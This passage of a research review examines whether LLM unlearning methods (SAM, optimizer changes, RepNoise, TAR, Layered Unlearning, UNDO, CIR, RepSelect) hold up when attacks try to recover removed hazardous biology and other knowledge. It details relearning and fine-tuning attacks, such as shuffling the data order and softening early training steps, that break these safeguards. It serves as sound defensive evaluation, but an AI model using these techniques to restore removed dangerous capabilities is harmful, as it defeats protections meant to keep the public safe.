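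UWC comes closer than OpenUnlearning to taking attacks into account. Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength because, of the metrics they compared, its scores before and after four kinds of disturbance, including jailbreak prompts and relearning, were the most strongly correlated. A model that scores well before an attack should therefore tend to score well afterward. But they measured this across models that ranged from barely changed to thoroughly unlearned, and a correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence of how the few best candidates rank. A developer has to choose among those candidates, and UWC does not attack them before choosing.

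### Unlearning with nearby weights in mind

Two later studies changed how the developer optimizes an ordinary method and then measured recovery. In the earlier one, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalize. (This is a separate paper from the twelve-method comparison by Fan, Wang and colleagues.)

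Ordinary unlearning minimizes a forget loss $\ell_f$, which is low when the model has forgotten, plus a retain loss $\ell_r$. It evaluates both at the current weights $\theta$. A relearning attack then moves the weights a little, and if the forget loss rises steeply nearby, a little is enough. SAM asks for a low forget loss everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta) \right]$$

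Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights, standing in for the attacker, and $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, which is the direction that undoes the unlearning most quickly.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction, so that $\delta = \rho \nabla \ell_f / \|\nabla \ell_f\|_2$.
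3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss again at this worse position.
4. Go back to the original position and compute the gradient of the retain loss there.
5. Update the original weights with the gradients from steps 3 and 4.

For small $\rho$, the inner maximum is approximately $\ell_f(\theta) + \rho \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2$, so SAM adds a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss. Nothing in this expression specifically favors removing a fact from the weights. Training could lower it while leaving the knowledge in the weights, as long as small weight changes don't quickly bring the knowledge back. Relearning should therefore be slower whether or not the knowledge is gone.

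Fan, Jia and colleagues tested SAM on Zephyr with the biology part of WMDP. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 to 60 samples from the forget set and averaged the results over five random draws. The table converts their scores to accuracy. The original model scores about 64% on WMDP biology and 58% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | After 20 samples, 1 epoch | After 20 samples, 3 epochs | After 60 samples, 1 epoch |
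|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM makes NPO and gradient difference much more robust. One epoch of training on 20 samples restored about 45% of the accuracy that plain NPO had removed, but only about 10% of what NPO with SAM had removed. Training on 60 samples restored almost all of the lost accuracy for plain NPO and about three quarters with SAM. SAM also made NPO more resistant to fine-tuning on news articles, mathematics problems and film reviews, and the adversarial prefix designed by Łucki and colleagues no longer raised the model's accuracy.

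RMU gained much less. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers while the attacker can change all of them. Extending SAM's perturbations from those three layers to the first seven helped somewhat.

The most resistant models had lost general knowledge even before they were attacked. NPO with SAM scored 42% on MMLU, 16 points below the original model. RMU with SAM kept nearly all its general knowledge, but 20 samples brought back most of its hazardous knowledge. None of the six combinations was both useful and resistant.

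Fan, Jia and colleagues also used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and then has to forget them. It measures how closely the model reproduces passages and how well it answers questions about them, each from 0 to 100. On the books, they varied $\rho$ over a hundredfold range. All the unlearned models scored zero on both measures before the attack.

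| Books task | Verbatim recall after relearning | Answers about the books after relearning | Retained knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 67.5 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.001$ | 70.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.01$ | 58.4 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 53.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 |

The original model scored 99.6 for recall, 58.3 for answers and 67.0 for retained knowledge. This small sweep is valuable because it reports scores after an attack across a range of defense settings. The best setting, $\rho = 0.01$, lowered the recovery of both recall and answers by 7 to 9 points, but no setting came close to withstanding the attack. At the largest value of $\rho$, verbatim recall still returned to 53, and the model kept barely a third of the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

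On the news articles, SAM made even less difference. After relearning, verbatim recall was 51.5 with SAM and 56.6 without it, compared with 58.3 for the original model.

### Changing the optimizer

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the unlearning objectives the same and changed the optimizer, the algorithm that turns a loss into weight updates. Most unlearning studies use Adam, which relies on exact gradients. Lang and colleagues compared Adam with Sophia, which also uses curvature, and with several cruder optimizers, such as signSGD and signAdam, which keep only the sign of each component of the update.

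The crudest type, zeroth-order optimization, never computes a gradient. It estimates one by nudging the weights $x$ in random directions $u_i$ and comparing the loss $f$ on either side:

$$\hat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\, u_i$$

Here $q$ is the number of directions and $\mu$ is the size of the nudge. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss nearby. Zeroth-order optimization therefore resembles SAM, but it uses the average loss over nearby weights instead of the worst-case loss. Lang and colleagues also built a hybrid that alternates between Adam and zeroth-order updates, usually switching every 20 steps, and ends with zeroth-order updates.

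They tested the resulting models with relearning, mostly for 100 steps on part of the forget set, and with quantization, which rounds the weights to 4 bits to save memory. Quantization is not designed to recover anything, but rounding can cancel the small weight changes that unlearning made.

Lang and colleagues show the relearning results as graphs. On MUSE, of the basic optimizers, zeroth-order optimization allowed the least recovery, and the hybrid beat Adam, signAdam and SAM on the books task. On WMDP, where relearning used 40 forget-set samples, the hybrid again beat Adam and SAM, but pure zeroth-order optimization overtook it as the attack ran for more epochs. The signSGD and signAdam models had resisted quantization better than Adam's, but they only occasionally resisted relearning better.

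The exact figures reported for MUSE appear to be quantization results. Some columns are labeled "attack", but the original model's scores also drop in those columns, which relearning on the forget set would not cause. The table gives the figures for NPO on the Harry Potter books before and after the apparent quantization.

| Optimizer | Verbatim recall | Answers about the books | Retained knowledge |
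|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| Adam with SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

Rounding the Adam model's weights restored nearly all the knowledge that a quantized version of the original model shows. It restored none in the hybrid model, which had retained slightly more than the Adam model before rounding. This is the best evidence so far for the view that ordinary methods fail because of how researchers run them.

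Surviving quantization, though, is much easier than surviving a strong attack, because quantization is a fixed operation that nobody tuned to recover knowledge. On the news task, the hybrid model also had not forgotten the articles it was meant to forget. Before quantization, it still scored 35.9 on questions about them, compared with 64.0 for the original model.

Lang and colleagues also tuned the optimizers unequally. On the books task, they trained the ordinary optimizers for one epoch at learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. They trained the zeroth-order and hybrid versions for 1,000 steps at learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and could choose among checkpoints saved every 100 steps. They cite earlier evidence that a higher learning rate protects against quantization. Some of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from larger weight changes rather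 than the type of optimizer, and running Adam at the same learning rates would show how much.

Another explanation they offer is that zeroth-order optimization leads to a different region of the space of possible weights. They found that forgetting and retention stayed stable along a straight line from the Adam model to the signSGD or signAdam model, but not along the line to the zeroth-order model. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary tuning runs with different seeds and learning rates share one region. Neither study tested this directly, but if both findings hold generally, a search over the usual settings may keep producing similar models, and a developer would have to change something more basic to get a different result under attack.

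### Slower recovery and failed recovery

These results show that settings affect how much an attack recovers with a given amount of effort, but not yet that any setting makes recovery fail. If a longer or better-tuned attack eventually reaches the same accuracy, the setting has only slowed recovery. Recovery fails if accuracy levels off well below the original model's, whatever the attacker tries.

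By this standard, SAM slowed recovery. NPO with SAM was at 30% after one epoch on 20 samples, 41% after three epochs on the same number, and 55% after one epoch on 60 samples. Carlini and colleagues judge whether an attack stopped too early by checking whether more steps increase its success, and here they clearly do. Fan, Jia and colleagues varied the attack's data, number of samples and number of epochs, but they report no search over its learning rate, although an attacker facing a flat loss would naturally try a higher one.

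The accuracy reached under SAM is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the 63% reached without it. The 41% is about what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models score without having learned the material, and 55% is about the best score large models got from the answer options alone. Some knowledge may really be gone from the SAM models. A longer attack, along with the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge, would help settle this.

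The optimizer study leaves the same question open. On WMDP, the two most resistant optimizers swapped ranks as relearning continued, so comparing them at one stopping point can mislead. Lang and colleagues varied the number of steps and tried relearning on the retain set as well as the forget set, but they don't describe searching over the attack's learning rate.

Slower recovery can still help a developer if it makes misuse much harder. Raising the number of documents needed from 20 to 60 does not do that, because fine-tuning on 60 documents takes little time on one machine, and anybody who can fine-tune on 20 documents can fine-tune on 60.

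Careful tuning can therefore turn nearly complete recovery of knowledge into partial recovery under a light attack, mainly for methods that had already damaged the model. It has not produced an ordinary method that both keeps the model useful and stops knowledge from returning under a strong attack. There is no direct evidence yet that ordinary methods failed only because researchers tuned them badly.

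### What an equal-budget comparison would take

None of the studies covered here gave attack and defense equal tuning budgets. Deeb and Roger searched widely for attacks but varied only one coefficient in their sweep of RMU's strength. Dorna and colleagues gave each defense a similar tuning budget but used a single relearning recipe. Fan, Jia and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the retain weight, NPO's $\beta$ and SAM's $\rho$, so their imbalance favored the defense.

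RTT would be a good basis for a fair comparison. Its attacker gets 36 settings, so the developer would get 36 as well. The attacker's settings take 12 training runs per unlearned model (six learning rates on each of two choices of test facts).

The developer would reject any setting that lowered general ability by more than an agreed limit, then choose the remaining setting with the lowest accuracy after the attack. Both sides would report results on questions they had not used for tuning. The researchers would also attack the original model and a control that never learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model could serve as the original and their filtered model as the control, as long as the unfiltered one had learned the chosen facts and the filtered one had not.

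Working in stages would halve the 432 attack runs per method that a full search needs:

| Stage, for one method | Unlearning runs | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Train 36 settings and attack each at three learning rates on one choice of test facts | 36 | 108 |
| Attack the six best models in full | – | 72 |
| Retrain the winner with three new random seeds and attack each model in full | 3 | 36 |
| Total | 39 | 216 |

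The attacks in the first stage would have to continue until accuracy stopped rising. Otherwise the search would pick models that relearn slowly, when it is supposed to distinguish slow relearning from actual removal of knowledge.

For four methods, the staged version takes 1,020 runs, plus 24 for the original model and the control. Yang and colleagues report 8.4 GPU-hours for seven NPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 1.2 GPU-hours per run. If an attack run takes about as long, the whole comparison would need around 1,250 GPU-hours, less than a week on eight GPUs. Testing more sets of facts would multiply the compute needed, but one set would be enough to check the objection for these methods. If accuracy under the best of 36 settings still returned to nearly its original level, poor tuning would be an unlikely explanation for that method's failure. If accuracy leveled off near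 the control while the model stayed useful, the earlier negative results would have depended on the settings.

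## Whether methods designed to resist recovery hold

Better settings have slowed recovery after ordinary unlearning but haven't stopped it. RMU, NPO and gradient difference may be the wrong methods to tune, because their objectives don't account for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Other methods do account for this, and if knowledge can be recovered after those too, it becomes hard to blame the negative results on weak baselines.

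### How RepNoise and TAR work

RepNoise's developers wanted to stop a chat model from answering harmful requests, so its target is an ability rather than a list of facts. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha L_{\text{forget}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first two terms are the same as in gradient difference. The third measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. Lowering this distance at every layer is supposed to remove the information that later fine-tuning would build on. The developers reported that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates could break the protection.

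TAR works in two stages. The first resembles RMU and pushes activations on forget-set text toward random vectors. The second stage then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a fine-tuning attack from a prepared set and run it on a copy of the model.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts forget-set text.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident, while also training on the retain set.

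Written as one objective, this is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim A}\left[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \right] + \beta\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $A$ is the set of simulated attacks. In the model that TAR's developers released, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is lowest when the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words.

In step 3, TAR computes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights, treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This shortcut avoids the difficult task of tracing how a change to the original weights would carry through the attack's many training steps.

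TAR's objective rewards any model that is hard to fine-tune on the forget set. Removing the knowledge would achieve that, but so would making training unstable.

### What outside testers found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested RepNoise and TAR by attacking models that the methods' developers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack the developers said their methods could withstand. A badly trained defense or an unfair attack therefore can't explain the results.

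RepNoise's developers always presented the attack data in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the code and settings but shuffled the data, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The attack worked even more consistently when they replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library.

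About three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the attack data, so some of this recovery could be new learning. In an experiment without this overlap, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. Those examples contained no harmful answers, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

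Deeb and Roger reached the same conclusion with RTT. They took a RepNoise model from its developers, divided RepNoise's training data into groups with little overlap, and tried more learning rates and epoch counts than usual. Accuracy on the held-out group rose as high as it did when they fine-tuned the original model. They ran the search on both models, so picking the best of many results would have inflated the accuracy of both. RepNoise had made recovery harder in that an attacker needed some extra training runs to find settings that worked.

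Deeb and Roger suggest that, in general, a wide enough search defeats methods designed to resist recovery. Their own evidence comes from one method, and for TAR they relied on its developers' report that LoRA gets around the protection.

Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper on a TAR-protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP biology to about 45%. Over five runs with different random seeds, the highest accuracy for each attack exceeded 60%, compared with 71% for the model before unlearning. The developers' figures fell within the range of the reruns, so their results were real but came from too few runs.

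The variation led Qi and colleagues to examine the training curves. In the unsuccessful attacks, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply. They suspect these steps changed the weights enough to break the model. When they made the attack gentler at the start, with no noticeable increase in compute, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR seems to have worked largely by making fine-tuning unstable, which its objective allows.

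Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set, which should not contain the hazardous material, also restored much of the lost accuracy. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the attacks that used the forget set, because those could have taught the model some answers.

This helps explain why TAR stayed near chance in the benchmark by Che and colleagues. Their longest fine-tuning attacks ran for about 50 steps, while Qi and colleagues trained for 1,000. If training is unstable at first, a short attack may end before it stabilizes.

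Averaging the test results also hid TAR's weakness. Its developers ran 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, and gave the average accuracy in their main table. If those two had brought accuracy back to 70% and the other 26 had left it at 25%, the average would have been 28%, which looks like almost complete protection even though an attacker needs only one method that works.

### What TAR cost the model

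Earlier results left open whether a TAR model could be both usable and resistant. Qi and colleagues measured two versions from TAR's developers. The last row of the table gives the average perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and higher values usually mean less fluent answers.

| | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
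|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, usual format | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The second version could hold a conversation fairly well but could hardly do school mathematics, and it often wrote nonsense when asked simple questions such as what microbiology is. Despite this damage, this was the version that lost its protection in the reruns.

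The first version had another weakness. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the answer from the full reply, accuracy rose from chance to more than 45%. They interpret this as retained knowledge about bioweapons, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test. The change of format may have restored the model's ability to guess. TAR's developers later found that biology text had contaminated the first version's retain set, and the second version no longer showed the jump.

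Qi and colleagues don't conclude that either method is beyond repair. They ask developers to state which attacks a defense can withstand. They compare this to safe ratings, which may certify only that a safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### Tuned defenses and fixed attacks

The studies by Deeb and Roger and by Che and colleagues searched more widely over attacks than over defenses. Papers that introduce a defense often do the opposite, adjusting the method until it works and then testing it against an attack with few settings. RepNoise's main tests used three learning rates, and changing the order of the data was enough to overturn the result.

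The table shows how hard developers attacked their own methods. It includes four newer ones, which the rest of this section explains.

| Method | Model size | Developers' main fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 7 billion | 3 learning rates, up to 10,000 examples, one data order |
| TAR | 8 billion | 28 configurations, up to 5,000 steps, results averaged |
| Layered Unlearning | 7 billion | 1 setting, two formats of training data, best epoch |
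| UNDO | 100 million to 2 billion | 10 learning rates for 500 steps on the small models, best result |
| CIR | 8 billion | 100 epochs on other facts from the same field |
| RepSelect | 8 to 16 billion | 10 epochs on other examples of the same kind, best epoch |

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* in response to RTT. They suspect that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses all the unlearned facts, so fine-tuning on some of them switches it off and brings back the rest.

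Layered Unlearning is meant to create several such mechanisms. It divides the forget set into groups, for example A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If an attacker fine-tunes on B, the mechanisms that cover B should stop working, but the one that covers only A should remain.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr with WMDP, allowing accuracy on the retain set to fall by at most 10%. They attacked each model by training it on multiple-choice questions and, separately, on plain text about the same facts. The table gives accuracy on the group the attacker did not train on.

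| Trained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B → C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

With layering, an attacker who knows only facts from C recovers little about A, particularly when training on questions, but one who knows facts from A recovers more about C than after ordinary RMU. A developer can't choose which facts an attacker will have, so the highest figure matters most. It is 54% with layering and 50% without.

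Layering helped SimNPO more, lowering the highest accuracy after an attack from 55% to 47%. Guessing might account for most of the remaining 47%.

These figures come from the method's own developers, who used one fixed attack setting for every model. They note that this setting was enough to break ordinary RMU and SimNPO, but a setting that breaks an ordinary method may be too weak for a new one, as Deeb and Roger found with RepNoise. Plain text was a stronger attack on layered RMU than questions were, raising accuracy by about 10 points when the attacker had a later group and wanted to recover an earlier one. Testing with questions alone would have missed this. Layering also needed careful tuning at every stage.

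Even if a method resisted recovery completely, that would not show that the facts were gone. Qian and colleagues say group A stays hidden because one suppressing mechanism survives the attack. This is close to the case that Deeb and Roger acknowledged RTT might miss, in which a method hides different facts in different parts of a network.

### Copying the model without its weights

A more direct way to remove hidden knowledge is to discard the weights that hold it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* does this by training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned one, a process called distillation.

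The idea came from the experiment with an "oracle" model that had never seen the forget set. Even after the original model learned to copy the oracle, it relearned the forget set quickly, but a copy that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies gave almost identical outputs, so the first relearned faster because of what it had kept from its earlier training.

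There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. If the copy starts from random weights, anything it learns about the forgotten facts has to come through the outputs of the model it imitates. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's definition,

$$I(\theta_{\text{copy}}, Y) \leq I(\text{outputs}, Y).$$

If unlearning has removed every trace of an answer from the outputs used in distillation, the distilled copy can't contain it, even if the unlearned model's weights still do. Any traces left in the outputs can pass to the copy, so the result depends on the first round of unlearning. On arithmetic, for example, distillation helped less after RMU, which had left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose.

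Starting from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. The paper's cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model, with the unlearned model as its teacher. A higher $\alpha$ makes the result more resistant to relearning, but the repair takes more compute.

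The clearest results come from very small models. A 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean and then had to forget Korean. A 300-million-parameter model had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The attackers trained on the forgotten material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and the paper reports the best result at every step. For Korean, this meant about 8 million tokens of text.

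Under that attack, gradient difference, RMU and a method that maximizes uncertainty on the forget set all lost their effect quickly. RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimization, each tried at eight settings, largely did too. UNDO held up much better. At its strongest setting, it matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train that model.

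UNDO's result is the best positive one so far in one respect, because the attack was well tuned and the comparison included a model that had never learned Korean. The attack taught both models some Korean, but UNDO's model learned it no faster than the comparison model did.

UNDO had a clear lead over other methods on small models, but not on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model with about 2 billion parameters. For this model, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.25$ with no noise and distilled on 300 million tokens. They tried at least seven kinds of relearning attack at various learning rates, and ran all of them against UNDO so that the choice of attack would not favor it. UNDO made RMU and the uncertainty method more resistant to relearning on both biology and cybersecurity. But it also reduced MMLU accuracy by about 5 points, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and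 retained ability.

With $\beta = 0$, the damage step only multiplies every weight by 0.75, which by itself erases nothing. Anyone could undo it by dividing by the same number. Any removal has to happen during the repair, and the repair was short. When the researchers damaged the model more, it never recovered:

| Share of the old weights given up ($\alpha$) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
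| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They attribute this to too little training. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models needed 20% to 35% as much data as their pretraining. Gemma-2-2B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, so the same proportion would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, well over a thousand times what they used. A company that already plans to distill a model could do much of this training as part of the distillation, but for anyone else the method is closer to training a new model than to editing an existing one.

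UNDO is therefore a serious counterexample to the claim that unlearning after pretraining can only hide knowledge, at least for broad skills in tiny models. The evidence comes from its developers' own tests, and the version that worked best has not yet worked at 2 billion parameters.

### Unlearning only what is specific to a fact

Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang have tried to get the same result without retraining the model. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, they argue that ordinary unlearning changes the wrong things. When they unlearned the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model also unlearned the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely, such as damaging the model's representation of the word "capital", and most have nothing to do with France.

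If unlearning dangerous biology works like this, it mainly breaks general biological concepts. An attacker who trains the model on other biology facts would then repair those concepts, and the unlearned facts would return because unlearning had not changed what was specific to them. This would explain why RTT works so well.

CIR is designed to leave the general concepts intact. It records the activations and gradients that the forget set produces in the model's MLP layers, on the assumption that these layers store most factual knowledge. It then removes the common directions from each and computes the weight update from what remains. The main version removes 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, plus the average of each.

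The paper also challenges the earlier negative results. Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack, and recorded how far accuracy had fallen by the time the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The attack generally restored the accuracy lost after that point, but not the accuracy lost before it. They conclude that Deeb and Roger found almost no robustness because that study allowed 5% damage.

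The comparison with Deeb and Roger is loose, since their 5% limit applied to accuracy rather than loss. Sondej and Yang also found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error. A stricter limit would not have helped the ordinary methods. When Sondej and Yang held their baselines, gradient difference and representation rerouting, to the same 0.1%, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so there was almost no forgotten knowledge to recover.

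CIR did much better on Llama-3.1-8B. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning on other facts from the same field, its remaining reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times that of the best baseline, even though the baselines could do 30 times as much damage. CIR took less than 3 GPU-seconds per fact. Sondej and Yang tuned the method on a fifth of the questions and reported results on the rest, which guards against settings that worked only by luck. But the reported set had only 112 biology questions, and if one fifth of those served as the test after relearning, the result is based on about 22 questions.

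The 30-fold multiple also depends on how much of a reduction the baseline keeps. If that is half a point, 30 times as much is 15 points, which would be useful but far from complete forgetting.

### The fairest comparison so far

*RepSelect*, a later paper by Sondej, Yang and Adam Mahdi, comes closest to the tuning search that the earlier negative studies lacked. It ran 30 tuning trials for each of six methods, its own and five ordinary ones that included gradient difference, NPO and RMU. For each method, it chose the settings that left the least knowledge after a fine-tuning attack. The five trials mentioned earlier apply to a separate test with prompts. It also held every method to the same small limit on how much the model's predictions on ordinary text could change.

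The method, like CIR, weakens the directions that many texts share, but it does so gradually. If $a$ is an activation and $v_i$ is one of the $k$ strongest directions in the forget set's gradients, with strength $\lambda_i$, the adjusted activation is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right) \langle a, v_i \rangle\, v_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest one shrinks to 1% of its size, and the weakest one stays as it is. The method treats the gradients in the same way.

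Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B support the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of each weight change fell within the 50 strongest directions in the forget set's activations. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack and between 33% and 41% for the ordinary unlearning methods, so the attack was working on the same directions that those methods had changed. The share for RepSelect was about 6%.

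The experiments tested RepSelect on three models and five targets, which ranged from hazardous biology to flattery. The largest model had 15.7 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. After relearning, the remaining drop in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best ordinary method, in every combination of model and target. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original. One run took 5 to 20 minutes. An attack designed around RepSelect's mechanism did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

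Ordinary methods failed even after 30 tuning trials aimed at surviving the attack, which is strong evidence against poor tuning as the explanation for their failure under this limit on damage. On text about animal abuse, they caused as much forgetting as RepSelect before the attack, but relearning reversed all of it. On hazardous biology, they caused almost no forgetting within the limit, so that result is weaker evidence of what they could do under a looser limit. RepSelect, tuned in the same way, did much better, which no one could have predicted from studies that attacked only the older methods.

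As suspected, the tuning runs also showed that the best settings depend on whether models are selected by their results before or after an attack. Longer unlearning improved results before an attack but worsened them afterward.

In this comparison, though, the defense had the advantage. RepSelect's developers tuned it against one kind of fine-tuning attack and then scored it against the same attack, apparently on the same questions (95 for biology). They did let the attacker pick the best of ten epochs. RepNoise and TAR also looked strong against attacks their own developers chose, until other people varied the settings. CIR and RepSelect share their lead researchers, so the second paper is not an independent check on the first.

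It is also unclear whether RepSelect removes facts or only blocks them with a change that fine-tuning on other facts does not reach. The second is plausible because RepSelect is designed to avoid the directions an attacker uses. However, RTT did recover invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had hidden one by one, so hiding facts individually does not always protect them from this kind of attack. An obvious next test would be to run RTT on a RepSelect model with Deeb and Roger's full range of learning rates, and RepSelect's code is public.

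## Whether the result extends to other knowledge and larger models

Nearly all the evidence for and against recovery comes from a few forget domains and from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Other kinds of knowledge might be easier to remove, and larger models might respond differently to the same method.

### What each forget domain can show

The table lists the domains that the main studies used.

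| Forget domain | How the model learned it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Closest to what developers want to remove | Answer options contain hints, and some questions overlap |
| Years of historical events | Pretraining | Independent facts, few clues in the options | Harmless and probably very common in training text |
| School subjects (MMLU) | Pretraining | Wide range of fields | Only whole categories are independent of each other |
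| Random Birthdays | Fine-tuning | Certain independence | Artificial facts, learned just before unlearning |
| TOFU's invented authors | Fine-tuning | Easy comparison with a model that never saw the authors | Many linked questions about each author |
| Harry Potter books and BBC news (MUSE) | Fine-tuning | Tests word-for-word recall, which matters for copyright | The model may also know the books from pretraining |

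Deeb and Roger ran the same methods and attack on four of these domains, so their study is the best place to look for differences between them. For the school subjects, they sorted MMLU into ten categories with little overlap and used four as T, one as V, and five as the retain set. The attacker therefore had to recover knowledge of a field that the training data didn't cover. They left out WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, partly because the benchmark's developers had concentrated on biology and cybersecurity.

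Recovery rates were at least 88% for hazardous science, historical years and school subjects. These domains have little in common apart from how the model learned them, so the negative result is unlikely to be specific to WMDP. The fourth domain, Random Birthdays, gave a very different result.

### Random Birthdays and its correction

Deeb and Roger wanted one set of facts that were certain to be independent of each other, so they paired randomly generated names with random years of birth. No model could already know these facts, so they fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning them and running RTT as usual.

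In the first version of Deeb and Roger's paper, RTT recovered the birthdays, in line with the other three domains. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new, unique pairs and repeated the experiment. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, and stayed high only for RMU. They corrected the paper and described the mistake in an appendix.

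A rate below 35% is close to the lowest that the test can produce. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after RTT. If the original model scores about 98%, the accuracy that Deeb and Roger reached before unlearning in their experiment with frozen layers, total ignorance would give a recovery rate of

$$\frac{31.2\%}{98\%} \approx 32\%.$$

Gradient difference and wrong-answer training seem to have removed nearly all of the knowledge that RTT can detect. This is the clearest case in which recovery failed after ordinary unlearning.

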